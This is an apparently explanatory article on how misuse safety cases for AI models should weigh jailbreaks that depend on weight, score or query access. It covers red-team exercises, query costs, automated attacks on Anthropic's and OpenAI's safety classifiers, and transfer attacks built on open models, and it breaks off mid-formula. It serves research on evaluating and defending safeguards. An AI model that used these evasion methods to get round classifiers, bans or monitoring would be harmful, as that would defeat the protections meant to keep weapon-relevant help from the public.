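# How safety cases should weigh attacks that need weights, scores or only queries

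## What does a misuse safety case claim, and where does the attacker's access enter it?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to deploy in a stated way. Engineers have long written them for nuclear plants and aircraft, and since about 2024 researchers and AI companies have been adapting the method to large AI models. A developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic may offer the public a model that could help someone make a weapon or break into a computer network. A misuse safety case argues that the danger remaining after the developer adds safeguards, which are measures meant to stop misuse, is acceptable. The argument depends on how hard the safeguards are to defeat, and that depends a good deal on the attacker's access to the model. Someone with a copy of the model on their own machines can attack it in ways that a customer typing into a chat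 window cannot.

Safety cases began in the British nuclear industry, which formally introduced them in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). Under the older approach, a manufacturer showed that its product followed a list of design rules. A safety case has to show an outcome, and the reviewer treats the system as unsafe until the argument is persuasive. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into objectives, arguments that the system meets them, evidence for those arguments, and the scope within which the arguments hold. In the paper's sketch of a case for an AI model, the objective is to keep the chance of the model causing an event that kills 1,000 or more people below one in ten million per year. The scope includes who can access the model and how, so an argument that holds for a model behind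 a login may fail for the same model offered as a download.

Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners think they do. Feakins and colleagues object that AI safety cases tend to justify a finished product at release, whereas an aircraft maker builds its case from the first design decisions until the aircraft leaves service. They warn of "paper safety", where a safety case is written only to approve a decision already made.

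### Why the argument has to rest on safeguards

The simplest safety case for an AI model is an inability argument, which claims that the model lacks the capability to help much with a catastrophe. Buhl and colleagues based their 2024 sketch on this argument, using tests to show that the model stayed below certain capability thresholds. The argument doesn't rely on safeguards, so an attacker's skill at defeating them hardly matters.

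Developers of the leading models can no longer argue that those models are harmless in the domains that worry people most. In July 2025 OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent System Card* announced that the company would treat the product as "High" in biological and chemical capability and activate the corresponding safeguards. By November 2026 OpenAI was rating both of its GPT-6.2 models High in biology and chemistry and "Critical", the next level up, in cybersecurity, as EconoTimes reported in *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). A developer that has published such ratings can still argue that society has grown more resilient, for instance because defenders have hardened critical infrastructure, an argument that the UK's AI Security Institute mentions in *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*. Otherwise its safety case depends on its safeguards.

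The fullest worked example of a case built on safeguards comes from researchers at that institute, a government body that tests AI models, and colleagues at the nonprofit Redwood Research and elsewhere. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) describes a hypothetical developer that serves an AI assistant over the internet. Refusal training teaches the model to decline harmful requests. Classifiers, which are separate models, read each prompt and answer and block any they judge harmful. The developer bans persistent offenders, reports the worst to the police, and uses identity checks to make it hard to open a second account after a ban. It also pays for reports of jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model so that its safeguards fail, and buys jailbreaks on black markets when the price comes within an amateur's reach. Every 24 hours it retrains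 the model and the classifiers on the jailbreaks it has found.

The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sorts such measures by purpose. System safeguards prevent users with access from getting harmful output, access safeguards keep dangerous people from gaining access, and maintenance safeguards keep the other two working over time. The institute excludes protection against model theft from this scheme. In the imagined deployment, only refusal training is part of the model itself. The other measures are features of the developer's service, so they give no protection once the model runs somewhere else.

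### Weights, logits and log-probabilities

A language model's weights, also called its parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts, commonly many billions of them. The weights and a fairly short program make up the model, so anyone with the weights file can run it. That person can also compute gradients, which show how small changes to the input or the weights would change the output.

The model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and writes its answer one token at a time. At each step it computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary, a raw score for how well that token would continue the text. A standard formula turns the logits into probabilities. If token *i* has logit *z*ᵢ, its probability is

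*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ),

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The log-probability, or logprob, is the natural logarithm of *p*ᵢ. With a vocabulary of three tokens and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities come to about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the logprobs to about −0.41, −1.41 and −2.41. The gaps between tokens are the same in logprobs as in logits, so a complete list of logprobs gives away nearly everything the logits would.

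These numbers matter to an attacker because they can change when the reply does not. Suppose a model refuses a harmful request, and the chance that it would have begun with a compliant word is 0.1 per cent. The attacker rewords the prompt and the chance rises to 1 per cent. The model will almost certainly still refuse, so an attacker who sees only text learns nothing, but one who sees logprobs can see that word's logprob rise from −6.9 to −4.6 and knows that the rewording helped. A classifier's score is useful in the same way, because the attacker learns from a block only that the score passed some limit, and from the score itself by how much.

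### Four levels of access

Most of the vocabulary for access comes from work on auditors, who look for the same vulnerabilities that attackers do. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) borrows its terms from software testing. Black-box access means sending inputs and reading outputs. White-box access means full access to the system, including weights and gradients, and grey-box access covers the many levels of partial access in between. Jailbreak researchers use the same three terms. For example, *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) classes an attack that reads logprobs as grey-box because it uses partial internal signals and no gradients.

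Grey-box access is too broad a category for a safety case, and papers disagree about what it includes. Casper and colleagues count fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model, as a white-box technique. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) class fine-tuning on one's own data as grey-box, along with access to logits and logprobs. They reserve white-box for those who can also rewrite the rule by which training adjusts the model. Reading scores and retraining a model are very different powers, so it is clearer to give each its own level.

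| Access level | What the attacker sees | What the attacker can change | Can the developer observe or stop the attack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight access | Everything inside the model, including logits and gradients | Everything: the model can run retrained and without classifiers | No, once the attacker holds a copy |
| Tuning access | Replies from the retrained model, but not its weights | The model's behaviour, through the training examples submitted | Yes: the provider can screen the examples, test the result and close the account |
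| Score access | Replies, and numbers behind them such as logprobs or a classifier's score | Only the prompt and a few settings | Yes: each query passes through the provider's service, which can also withdraw the numbers |
| Query access | Replies, or the fact of a block | Only the prompt and a few settings | Yes, if the provider recognises the queries for what they are |

The split between the two lowest levels predates OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in late 2022. *Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems* (2021) distinguished attackers who see a model's confidence in each possible answer from attackers who see only its decision.

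The last column separates weight access from everything else. Casper and colleagues describe "de facto white-box" access, in which an auditor can run any process on a model through an interface but cannot copy the parameters. Such an auditor can do almost everything else that someone with the weights can. The inability to copy them matters greatly for a safety case, because a developer that still hosts the model can monitor its use and intervene. In September 2026, as CBS News reported in *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons development*, Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used its Claude models in ways that could support weapons development. It could not have blocked them if they had been running a copy on their own computers.

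An attacker's knowledge of the design can vary independently of their level of access. Casper and colleagues call this "outside-the-box" access, and it can include source code, training data and the results of internal tests. For safeguards, Charnock and colleagues grade it in steps: a list of the measures in place, then their architecture, error rates and the thresholds at which they act, and finally direct use of the classifiers and the prompts used to train them. An attacker with only query access and a leaked design document may be better placed than one who has scores but doesn't know what produces them.

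The other is whether the attacker can probe the model and its classifiers separately. In the ordinary product they work together, and a failed attempt does not reveal which layer stopped it. Someone who can switch the layers on and off can defeat them one at a time, and can also find a weakness that another layer hides. The nonprofit SecureBio found such a weakness, and its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) covers versions of the model with the biological classifiers on and off. With full production safeguards, every version refused the requests in a test about evading screening, so testing only the production system would not have revealed the weakness. With the classifiers off, an early version rarely refused, so the classifiers had been providing nearly all of its protection on that task. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every request even without the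 classifiers.

### The claim tree

Developers already structure some public risk assessments as nested claims. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) addresses misalignment, the danger that a model acts on aims its developer did not intend, in eight numbered claims. Clymer and colleagues do the same for misuse, numbering each claim so that readers can see what it depends on.

The top-level claim, C0, is that the assistant does not raise the risk of a given class of harm above a threshold, T. The developer chooses the unit, which might be expected deaths per year or financial damage. Two other claims narrow the question, and a third covers whether the answer stays true over time.

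C1 is the claim that the assistant could push risk past T only by helping novices along a particular pathway. A novice here is someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend, and an effort counts as a misuse attempt only if it lasts more than two weeks. C1 rests on expert judgement about the results of capability tests. It also determines what access the case must consider, because a lone novice with that budget is a customer and has whatever the developer shows to customers. If the assistant could also push risk past T by helping a criminal group or a state, C1 is false and much of the argument beneath it needs redoing.

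C2 is the claim that, with the safeguards in place, risk along that pathway stays below the threshold T. It rests on three further claims: the developer will correct a dangerous deployment within a month of noticing it (C2.1), its evaluations give a cautious upper bound on the risk one month ahead (C2.2), and that bound is currently below the threshold (C2.3). The paper describes the month as a placeholder and tests it by simulating the sudden appearance of a universal jailbreak, one that works on nearly any harmful request with little further effort. In this example, risk takes three months to cross the threshold because an amateur's project is slow even with a helpful model. A month would be far too long if a few days of unrestricted access were enough to do the damage.

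Most of the detail is under C2.2, particularly in an exercise with a red team, people engaged to attack the system in order to measure its safeguards. Experts write a set of harmful requests that represent the pathway. Each red teamer tries to get them answered, and the developer plots requests answered against hours spent. Graders mark each answer from 0 to 1 by how close it comes to what an unprotected model would have given. Banning the testers would waste their time, so the developer instead adds the delay a ban would have caused, which a second team estimates by trying to get round the identity checks. The resulting curve shows the evasion cost, which is the effort needed to get a given number of harmful requests past the safeguards. A separate model then converts the curve into expected harm.

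The exercise bounds the risk only if it is conservative. The argument that it is conservative rests on four sub-claims: the requests are representative, the safeguards under test are no stronger than those in deployment, the red teamers are more skilled than novices and have comparable resources and enough motivation, and the model behaves in the test as it will in use. Further sub-claims cover the burden of bans, the conversion into harm and the worst case of a sudden collapse.

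C3 is short. The safeguards will stay in place, or improve, for as long as the deployment lasts.

### Where access comes in

The attacker's access enters this structure explicitly at two points. The first is the sub-claim about red teamers, C2.2.1.4. Part of its evidence is that the red team has at least the resources of novice attackers, including information about the system and its safeguards. In an appendix, Clymer and colleagues extend this to the testers' access to the model itself. They give the example of a developer that plans to publish a description of its safeguards at launch. If the red team has not seen that description, it is at a disadvantage and the estimate will be too optimistic.

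This sets a minimum for the red team's access but no maximum. The argument fails if the red team has less access than real attackers, but it still formally holds if the red team has far more, because the error is then on the side of caution. However, Clymer and colleagues themselves warn that over-cautious evaluations risk "crying wolf" and burdening companies unnecessarily.

The second point is C3. Its evidence is the developer's own procedural commitments and a judgement that nobody outside the company seems both motivated and able to remove the safeguards. C3 addresses weight access only through that judgement. A thief who copies the weights has in effect removed every safeguard that runs on the developer's servers, and can then train the model to stop refusing. Feakins and colleagues criticise another AI safety case, about cyberattacks, for resting a claim directly on evidence without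 an argument connecting them. C3 has the same structure, and much of the safety case depends on it.

Outsiders are also only part of the concern. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its bioweapon classifiers had been off for 11 months, across 133 million exchanges with contractors (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). The comparison is limited because contractors are not the general public, but no theft was involved. A safety case covering that traffic could have been wrong about C3 even if it was right about outsiders.

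### A break that needed the scores

Suppose a developer shows its red team the score its classifier gives each prompt. Customers never see the score, only a reply or a block. The testers reword a prompt again and again, lowering the score a little at a time, and after forty hours they have a universal jailbreak that the classifier lets through. Does this jailbreak count against deployment?

Red teams do work under such conditions. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes giving US and UK government testers direct access to classifier scores, details of the safeguards' architecture and unprotected versions of the model. Anthropic says the scores let the testers refine their attacks. The testers also built an automated system that developed a weak jailbreak into an effective universal one, though Anthropic does not say how much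 the scores contributed. CyberScoop reported that OpenAI gave UK AISI prototypes of its safeguards, models without guardrails and the use of its internal monitoring models.

The argument for counting the break is that the testers needed the scores only to find the prompt, and anyone who gets a copy can paste it into the ordinary product. If the testers had instead retrained the model until it stopped refusing, a customer with query access could not use the result, because the customer would still be querying the original model. A safety case therefore has to record the access needed to develop an attack separately from the access needed to use it.

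One argument against counting the break, or at least against counting it in full, is that the forty hours measure a search no novice could have carried out. Entering them unadjusted in the evasion-cost curve makes the safeguards look weaker than customers would find them. Counting every break found with privileged access at face value also encourages the developer to show the red team less, since that is the easiest way to make the safety case look better. Excluding such breaks altogether is no better, because the developer would then be relying on a real hole staying hidden merely because customers cannot see a number.

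The result can be used in the safety case under the rule that testers must have at least an attacker's access, but that rule doesn't determine how much weight the result should get. To weigh it, the developer needs to estimate how long the same break would have taken someone who saw only the model's replies and whether requests were blocked, and how likely such a person would be to get the prompt from someone else. The exercise measured neither.

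## How much cheaper does each level of access make an attack?

The developer whose red team searched for forty hours with the classifier's score in view needs to know how long the search would have taken without it. In published comparisons, seeing scores cuts the number of queries by a factor that ranges from ten to more than two hundred. The reduction depends on the target and the attacker's method, and it can shrink quickly when someone finds a better way to search without scores.

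### A lock with 20 dials

A combination lock with 20 dials, each with 1,000 settings, has 1,000²⁰, or 10⁶⁰, combinations. If the lock opens only when all 20 dials are right and gives no other feedback, a thief may have to try every combination.

With a display that counts the correct dials, the thief can turn the first dial until the count rises, leave it there and move on to the second. Each dial takes at most 1,000 tries, so 20,000 tries are enough for the whole lock. If each look at the display also showed how every possible turn of every dial would change the count, the thief could set one dial correctly per look and finish in about 20 steps.

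An attacker on a language model searches for tokens that, when added to a harmful request, make the model comply. With only query access, the attacker learns whether each attempt worked. With score access, the attacker also learns how close it came. With weight access, the attacker can use gradients to estimate the effect of every possible token change at once.

The thief analogy exaggerates the value of feedback, mainly because many different wordings can get past a real safeguard. If one wording in 10,000 gets through, an attacker guessing at random needs about 10,000 tries on average, which is fewer than the methodical thief may need with the display.

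The lock analogy also makes yes-or-no answers look less useful than they are. The combination contains about 199 bits of information, and a yes-or-no answer can carry up to one bit. If the thief could ask whether the first dial's setting is above 500, then keep halving the remaining range, ten questions would settle each dial and 200 would open the lock. The silent lock is hard to open because its answer to any guess is almost certain to be no. When the chance of a yes is one in a million, an answer carries about 0.00002 bits on average, compared with a full bit when the chance is even. A classifier's answers are closest to even odds near its decision boundary, the line between what it blocks and what it lets through. An attacker who can find prompts close to that line learns a good deal from each block.

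Gradients are an imperfect guide to which tokens an attack should use, because they predict the effect of very small changes and replacing a token is a large one. Tokens also affect each other, so a replacement that helped at one step may hurt after the next.

### What the searches have cost

The clearest measurement of how much scores help an attacker comes from image recognition. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) tested attacks on a standard image classifier under three conditions. Each attack tried to make the classifier report a randomly chosen wrong label by altering a photograph very slightly. When the attacker saw the probability of every label, the median attack took 11,550 queries and 99.2 per cent of attacks succeeded. With only the top label and its score, the median rose to 49,624 queries and success fell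 to 93.6 per cent. With labels alone, the median was 2.7 million queries and 90 per cent succeeded.

Hiding all the scores therefore multiplied the number of queries needed by about 230, and most of the increase came from hiding the last score. Without it, the attack had to submit many noisy copies of each image and estimate the score from how often the label stayed the same. The attack was still affordable. Ilyas and colleagues cite a commercial image filter that charged $2.40 per 1,000 predictions. At that price, the median attack would have cost about $28 with full scores and $6,500 with none.

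Better algorithms greatly reduced the number of queries needed within a few years. Earlier attacks on the same kind of classifier had needed millions of queries even with full scores. By 2020, *Simple and Efficient Hard Label Black-box Adversarial Attacks in Low Query Budget Regimes* aimed for label-only attacks that used fewer than 1,000 queries per image, though part of that work was on the easier task of causing any wrong label. The 2.7 million figure reflected the state of the art in 2018, so a developer still relying on it in 2020 would have been using an outdated estimate.

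Weight access also helped little against language models without the right algorithm. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, used gradients to choose 20 tokens that would make a model begin its answer by agreeing to a harmful request. Their search ran for 500 steps and tested 512 candidates at each, or 256,000 trials in total, whereas the ideal thief needed 20 steps. They tuned one string on 25 requests and tried it on 100 others. It worked on 98 per cent against Vicuna-7B and 84 per cent against Llama-2-7B-Chat, two small open models. Three older gradient methods with the same access to Llama-2 succeeded on 0, 1 and 35 per cent.

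For language models, the nearest thing to the image experiment is a 2025 study by Kaneko and Baldwin, *Bits Leaked per Query*. They treat each reply as a leak of information about whether the attack is succeeding, and derive a minimum number of queries:

*N* ≥ log₂(1/ε) / *I*,

where ε is the chance of failure that the attacker will tolerate and *I* is the leak in bits per query. For a 5 per cent chance of failure, a leak of 0.01 bits requires at least 432 queries and a leak of 0.1 bits at least 43. Doubling the leak halves the minimum.

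They then attacked seven models, including GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-R1, by jailbreaking them, extracting their hidden instructions and recovering text that they had been trained to forget. Attackers who saw only the answer needed about 1,000 queries. Those who saw logits needed about 100, and those who saw the model's full reasoning needed a few dozen. The last figure matters for a safety case because some products show written reasoning to every customer. A developer could hide the logits and still give attackers as much help by showing the reasoning.

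The measured query counts are better evidence than the theorem, because the theorem describes an attacker learning a hidden fact, while a jailbreaker has to find a prompt that works. Knowing that the current prompt fails only partly helps with that. The experiments are also limited, because the targets had no separate classifier guarding them, a jailbreak counted as a success if a moderation tool flagged the reply as harmful, and each attack stopped at 2,000 queries. In their results, Kaneko and Baldwin say that logits and reasoning together cut the number of queries by about one order of magnitude, but in their conclusion they say one to two.

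They found that an attacker who only paraphrased the request gained nothing from the logits, because paraphrasing doesn't use them. Scores help someone who has software to read them and adjust the next prompt. An amateur typing into a chat window would probably get little from a list of logprobs, so how much score access helps depends on the attacker's skill as well as on the model.

Most published jailbreaks don't need scores. *SoK*, a survey of jailbreak research by Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), lists 34 attacks. Six require full access to the model's internals, three combine queries with a surrogate model that the attacker controls, and the other 25 need only queries. Xu and colleagues agree that exposed scores make a search efficient, but they consider query-only attacks the broader threat because anyone with a chat account can try them.

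Query-only attacks can succeed with very few queries against a weakly defended model. *Diagnose Before You Refine* (2026) reports a query-only method that succeeded on an average of 84.4 per cent of standard test requests across five open models, using ten queries per request. Against Claude Haiku 5.5, the same method reached 14 per cent with five queries and 31 per cent with forty. The difference between targets is at least as large as many of the differences between access levels. Results like these are also hard to combine into a general estimate of the effort an attack takes, because each team sets its own query limit and its own rules for using helper models. *Fair ASR* (2026) documents this problem for query-only jailbreaks.

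### "The Attacker Moves Second"

In October 2025, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several universities tested 12 published defences, most of which were originally reported to stop almost all attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) defines three levels of access, which match weight, score and query access.

They used four kinds of attack: gradient search, a language model trained by reinforcement learning to write better attacks, an evolutionary search in which a language model rewrites the most promising prompts, and a contest with more than 500 human participants and $20,000 in prizes. For each defence, they picked the attack they thought most likely to work. The table sorts the main results by the feedback each attack used.

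| Feedback used | Attack | Result reported by Nasr and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients (weight access) | Gradient search on RPO, a protective prompt | 96% success |
| Probabilities (score access) | Trained attacker on RPO | 98% |
| Probabilities (score access) | Trained attacker on Circuit Breakers and StruQ, two forms of protective training | 100%, and every case tried |
| A filter's confidence score (score access) | Evolutionary search on four filters guarding Gemini 2.5 Pro | 90–94% on three filters, 71% on PIGuard |
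| Output only (query access) | Evolutionary search on two protective prompts, with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% and 99% |
| Output only (query access) | Human contestants | Every scenario broken by at least one person |

RPO was the only defence tested against both gradient-based and score-based attacks, and the score-based attack did better by two points. That is too little evidence to tell how much an attacker gains from having weights rather than just scores. The study does show that attackers at every level of access could break most of what they tried. The evolutionary search also needed few queries when it succeeded, with a median of between 14 and 46 across the various defences when the model behind them was Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5 Mini was harder to break, with success rates between 47 and 81 per cent and medians between 38 and 110 queries. Those medians exclude every scenario in which the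 search failed after 800 queries.

Nasr and colleagues considered gradient attacks on text still unreliable and recommended the other three kinds. Gradient methods have improved since then. In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents wrote new ones that reached 80 per cent success against an open safety classifier, compared with 48 per cent for the best of 33 existing methods.

A real score may rise when an attack is no closer to succeeding, unlike the display on the imaginary lock, which always counts correct dials. In one experiment, repeating a string many times raised the trained attacker's score, although this did not show that the defence had failed. For the evolutionary search, the researchers found log-probabilities unhelpful and had a second language model mark each attempt from 1 to 10.

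A misuse safety case should take into account that the study tested ten of its 12 defences against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that an AI system reads so that it acts against its user. The study tested only RPO and Circuit Breakers against requests for harmful content. Its lesson about weak testing still applies to misuse, but most of its percentages describe a different problem from a novice asking for help with a weapon.

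The paper's argument for assuming a knowledgeable attacker comes from cryptography, where the convention dates from Auguste Kerckhoffs in 1883. An evaluator should assume that the adversary knows the design and has ample computing power, because the result then reflects the strength of the defence rather than the tester's ignorance of it. For example, the defence MELON runs an AI agent a second time with a hidden dummy task and compares the two runs. The evolutionary search beat MELON 76 per cent of the time without being told about the second run, and 95 per cent of the time with a full description. Secrecy therefore lowered the attack's success rate by 19 percentage points, but that benefit would disappear once an attacker read the paper that describes MELON.

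Nasr and colleagues explicitly ask whether a defence works, not how hard it is to break. In their view, a defence that a cluster of graphics processors can break in 24 hours is not secure in any deep sense. That is the right standard for a cryptographer. But the safety case of Clymer and colleagues depends on how hard the defence is to break, because they claim only that novices will mostly fail or take too long. A defence that is breakable in principle may still support that claim. The Kerckhoffs assumption rules out counting the attacker's ignorance as a permanent part of the difficulty.

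### Breaking two leading classifiers one bit at a time

Nasr and colleagues avoided giving their evolutionary search only a success-or-failure signal because it couldn't measure progress that way, "essentially turning the problem into a random search". Commercial classifiers give attackers little more than such a signal, so hiding the score looked like strong protection.

In *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, the UK's AI Security Institute (Davies, Giglemiani et al., 2026) attacked two classifiers that screen for help with biological weapons: Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which guard Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the classifier that reads prompts to OpenAI's GPT-5. Each query revealed only whether the classifier had flagged it. The attack needed about 660,000 queries and $330 against Anthropic's system, and about 800,000 queries and $210 against OpenAI's. In both cases it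 produced a universal jailbreak, which worked on questions that the search had never used.

The researchers marked the answers against a list of specific technical details. Before the attack, GPT-5 and Claude both scored zero. Afterwards, GPT-5's answers averaged 75.6 per cent and Claude's averaged 25.5 per cent. Claude's average rose to 68 per cent when the researchers also used simple follow-up techniques such as asking again. These averages leave out empty replies, so a real user would have needed some extra attempts.

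At 26 to 50 cents per thousand queries, the bill is around one per cent of the novice's $30,000 budget in the example safety case. Several things separate that bill from the true cost:

- Developing the method took months of work by specialists. The published paper withholds important details, and when experienced engineers tried to rebuild the attack from it, the institute judged that they would need substantial further research.
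- The accounts were exempt from bans. Hundreds of thousands of queries produce a great many flags, and an ordinary account would probably have been closed early in the search. What bans add to the price is a question for a later section.
- The attack defeated only the classifiers. To stop the main model from refusing, the researchers used a simple jailbreak that a human had already found.
- The method assumes that a classifier gives the same verdict each time it sees the same text. Davies and colleagues did not test classifiers with a large random element.

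Anthropic confirmed that this was the first fully automated query-only attack it knew of to succeed against Constitutional Classifiers. OpenAI confirmed that it was the first automated attack on its classifier that didn't need a human-written starting point. Davies and colleagues point out that Anthropic designed its classifiers to resist less skilled people, who would have smaller query budgets and would struggle to build such an attack. The result refutes the general claim that an attack on a leading classifier needs scores, though not a safety case about novices. A developer can no longer dismiss a red team's discovery solely because attackers would lack access to scores.

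Before this, the best evidence on the strength of Constitutional Classifiers came from human attackers. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a public contest in which 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours and more than 300,000 chats trying to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. After seven days, four participants had answers to all eight, and one of the four had a universal jailbreak. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000. At $330, the automated search looks far cheaper, but the two exercises attacked different versions of the system, which guarded different models against different kinds of weapon.

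The contest also differed from real life in ways that helped the contestants. They learned at once from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas someone planning real harm would have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week, so a weakness found early in the week was still there at the end.

The figure of 3,700 hours includes the time of everyone who took part, even those who soon gave up, so it is a poor guide to how long a capable person needs. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives more useful numbers from later tests of several designs. Red teamers found four jailbreaks that worked on all the target questions against an older design, which checked prompts and answers separately. They reported spending an average of 27 hours on each. Against a newer design, which reads each answer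 together with the prompt that produced it, red teamers found one such jailbreak, which took 100 hours. They found none in more than 1,700 hours of testing the final version, which also needs much less compute to run.

In a footnote, Cunningham and colleagues report that an intermediate version also got through their paid programme without a universal jailbreak, but that experts outside the programme then found some, using automated tools and considerable effort. When one group of testers finds no universal jailbreak, that is evidence about what similar people could do, but others may still find one.

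Human attackers needed fewer queries than automated ones. Those four jailbreaks against the older design took 695,000 queries in all, or roughly 174,000 each, compared with 660,000 for the automated attack on its successor. Nasr and colleagues found the same pattern in 29 scenarios that both human contestants and an automated search attempted. The contestants collectively broke all 29, while the automated search broke 69 per cent in up to 800 queries. Because automation reduces human labour but uses more queries, a safety case that measures the difficulty of evasion only in hours of human effort, as the example case does, would miss most of what an automated attack requires and most of the opportunities to catch it.

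### How much ability a jailbroken model keeps

A jailbreak should count for less if the jailbroken model gives poor answers. Many jailbreaks ask the model to work in a cipher or play an elaborate role, which distracts it from the question. Researchers call this loss of ability the jailbreak tax. Cunningham and colleagues measured it for two attacks that scatter a request through a longer text and disguise the answer. Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74.2 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, but scored 32.3 and 49 per cent under the two attacks.

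Jailbreaks reduce the performance of stronger models much less. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, May 2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on Claude models of different strengths, using five sets of questions chosen mainly for their relevance to biology. The smallest model, Haiku 4.5, lost an average of 33.1 per cent of its normal score, while Opus 4.6, set to reason for as long as possible, lost 7.7 per cent. One reason is that stronger models are better at reading ciphers. In a review of transcripts, Opus 4.5 decoded several that Haiku 4.5 could not.

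Boundary Point Jailbreaking reduced Opus 4.6's ability by about 2 per cent. The researchers, who work at Anthropic, found that it got 92 to 100 per cent of 25 harmful biology prompts past the version of the company's classifiers then in use. No other jailbreak combined high evasion with so little loss of ability. Some ciphers got past the classifier more than half the time but reduced the model's ability by about a third, and the classifier blocked most of the remaining jailbreaks almost every time. Making Boundary Point Jailbreaking better at evading the classifier did not make the model's answers worse.

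Zhu and colleagues conclude that safety cases for leading models should not rely on jailbreaks causing a meaningful loss of ability. Their data support this for the strongest attacks on the strongest models, but there are two reasons to be careful about extending it to every task. First, they tried ten ways of asking each question and kept the best score for each jailbreak, which an attacker without the answers could not do so easily. Second, the questions were multiple-choice, while building a weapon takes many steps, over which mistakes accumulate. Losses were larger on questions that needed more reasoning: 21.8 per cent on GPQA Diamond, averaged across the models, against 12 per cent on a test that mostly needs recall. In a preliminary trial on a multi-step task, some of the jailbreaks reduced the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 by an average of 40 per cent.

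The example safety case already allows for this adjustment through the marks its graders give each answer. A developer can use those marks to give less weight to a clumsy cipher that makes the model's answers worse. The developer should measure this loss of quality for each jailbreak, on tasks similar to the attacker's, and repeat the measurement with each new model, since a cipher that severely degrades this year's model may barely affect the next.

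## Do attacks built on open models work against closed ones?

Some attacks built on open models also work against closed ones. In May 2026, researchers took 40 attacks they had developed on an open model and tried them unchanged on closed models. The attacks worked 90 per cent of the time against one closed model and 15 per cent against another. A model that the attacker controls and uses as a stand-in for the target, here the open model, is a surrogate, and using the finished attack on the target is a transfer attack. The attacker has access to the surrogate's weights while developing the attack, and then needs only query access to the target.

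Attacks that transfer from open models matter to a safety case because the developer can't see the search that produced them. Boundary Point Jailbreaking had to search on the target, and UK AISI notes that this triggers many flags. Someone who searches on a surrogate makes all those failed attempts on their own computer, and the developer sees only the finished prompts. An estimate of how long evasion takes will then be too high if it adds a delay for each expected ban. The developer also can't retrain its safeguards on the failed attempts, because it never receives them.

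Surrogates also weaken the argument that customers can't see a classifier's score. Customers can see every score their own surrogate produces, but this helps them attack the target only if changes that lower the surrogate's score also lower the target's.

### Surrogates with no connection to the target

Zou, Wang and colleagues' gradient search produced the first transfer results for language models in 2023. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (Cai, Arunasalam and colleagues, 2026) recounts that prompts optimised on the open models Vicuna and Guanaco succeeded more than 85 per cent of the time on GPT-3.5 and more than 45 per cent on GPT-4 and Claude 1. Vicuna was a favourable choice because its makers had trained it on ChatGPT conversations that users had shared. The GPT-3.5 figure may therefore not hold for attacks built on an open model with no connection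 to the target.

Later attempts to get broad transfer were often disappointing. *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) describes transfer as inconsistent and unpredictable, especially against models with heavy safety training, and cites *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* (Meade, Patel and Reddy, 2024) among other studies. *When Do Universal Image Jailbreaks Transfer Between Vision-Language Models?* studied attacks hidden in images across more than 40 open models and found transferable ones "extremely difficult to obtain". *TAO-Attack* (2026) used an improved gradient search on Vicuna to produce a string that worked 82 per cent of the time on GPT-3.5 Turbo, but success rates on GPT-4 Turbo and two Gemini models were low.

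Attacks that produce readable text have done better against recent models. *JailBound* (2026) used Qwen2.5-14B, an open model from Alibaba, as its surrogate. Its average transfer success rate was 36.3 per cent on GPT-4o, 29.5 per cent on GPT-4.1 and 32.9 per cent on GPT-5.1. GPT-5.1, the newest of the three, was easier to attack than GPT-4.1. *LLM-Agnostic Semantic Representation Attack* (2026) reports success rates of 44 to 47 per cent on GPT-4.1 for two versions of its method.

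The second study's attack was less successful against GPT-5, partly because a detection layer outside the model intercepted many of the harmful answers the attack had induced the model to begin. A developer that recorded only the final refusal would miss that the attack had defeated the model's own training and that only the detection layer had stopped the answer.

### What makes an attack carry over

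Angell and colleagues tested 33 jailbreak methods on 313 harmful requests across 20 open models, with ten replies to each prompt. They defined an attack's strength on a model as the average harmfulness of the ten replies. They checked how well strength on one model predicted success on another for all 380 ordered pairs.

The best predictions came from models that represent text in similar ways. To measure this similarity, the researchers gave both models 10,000 harmless prompts and listed, for each prompt, the 100 others that the model represented most similarly. If *G* and *G*′ are the two models' sets of neighbour links, the similarity is

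*m* = |*G* ∩ *G*′| / |*G* ∪ *G*′|,

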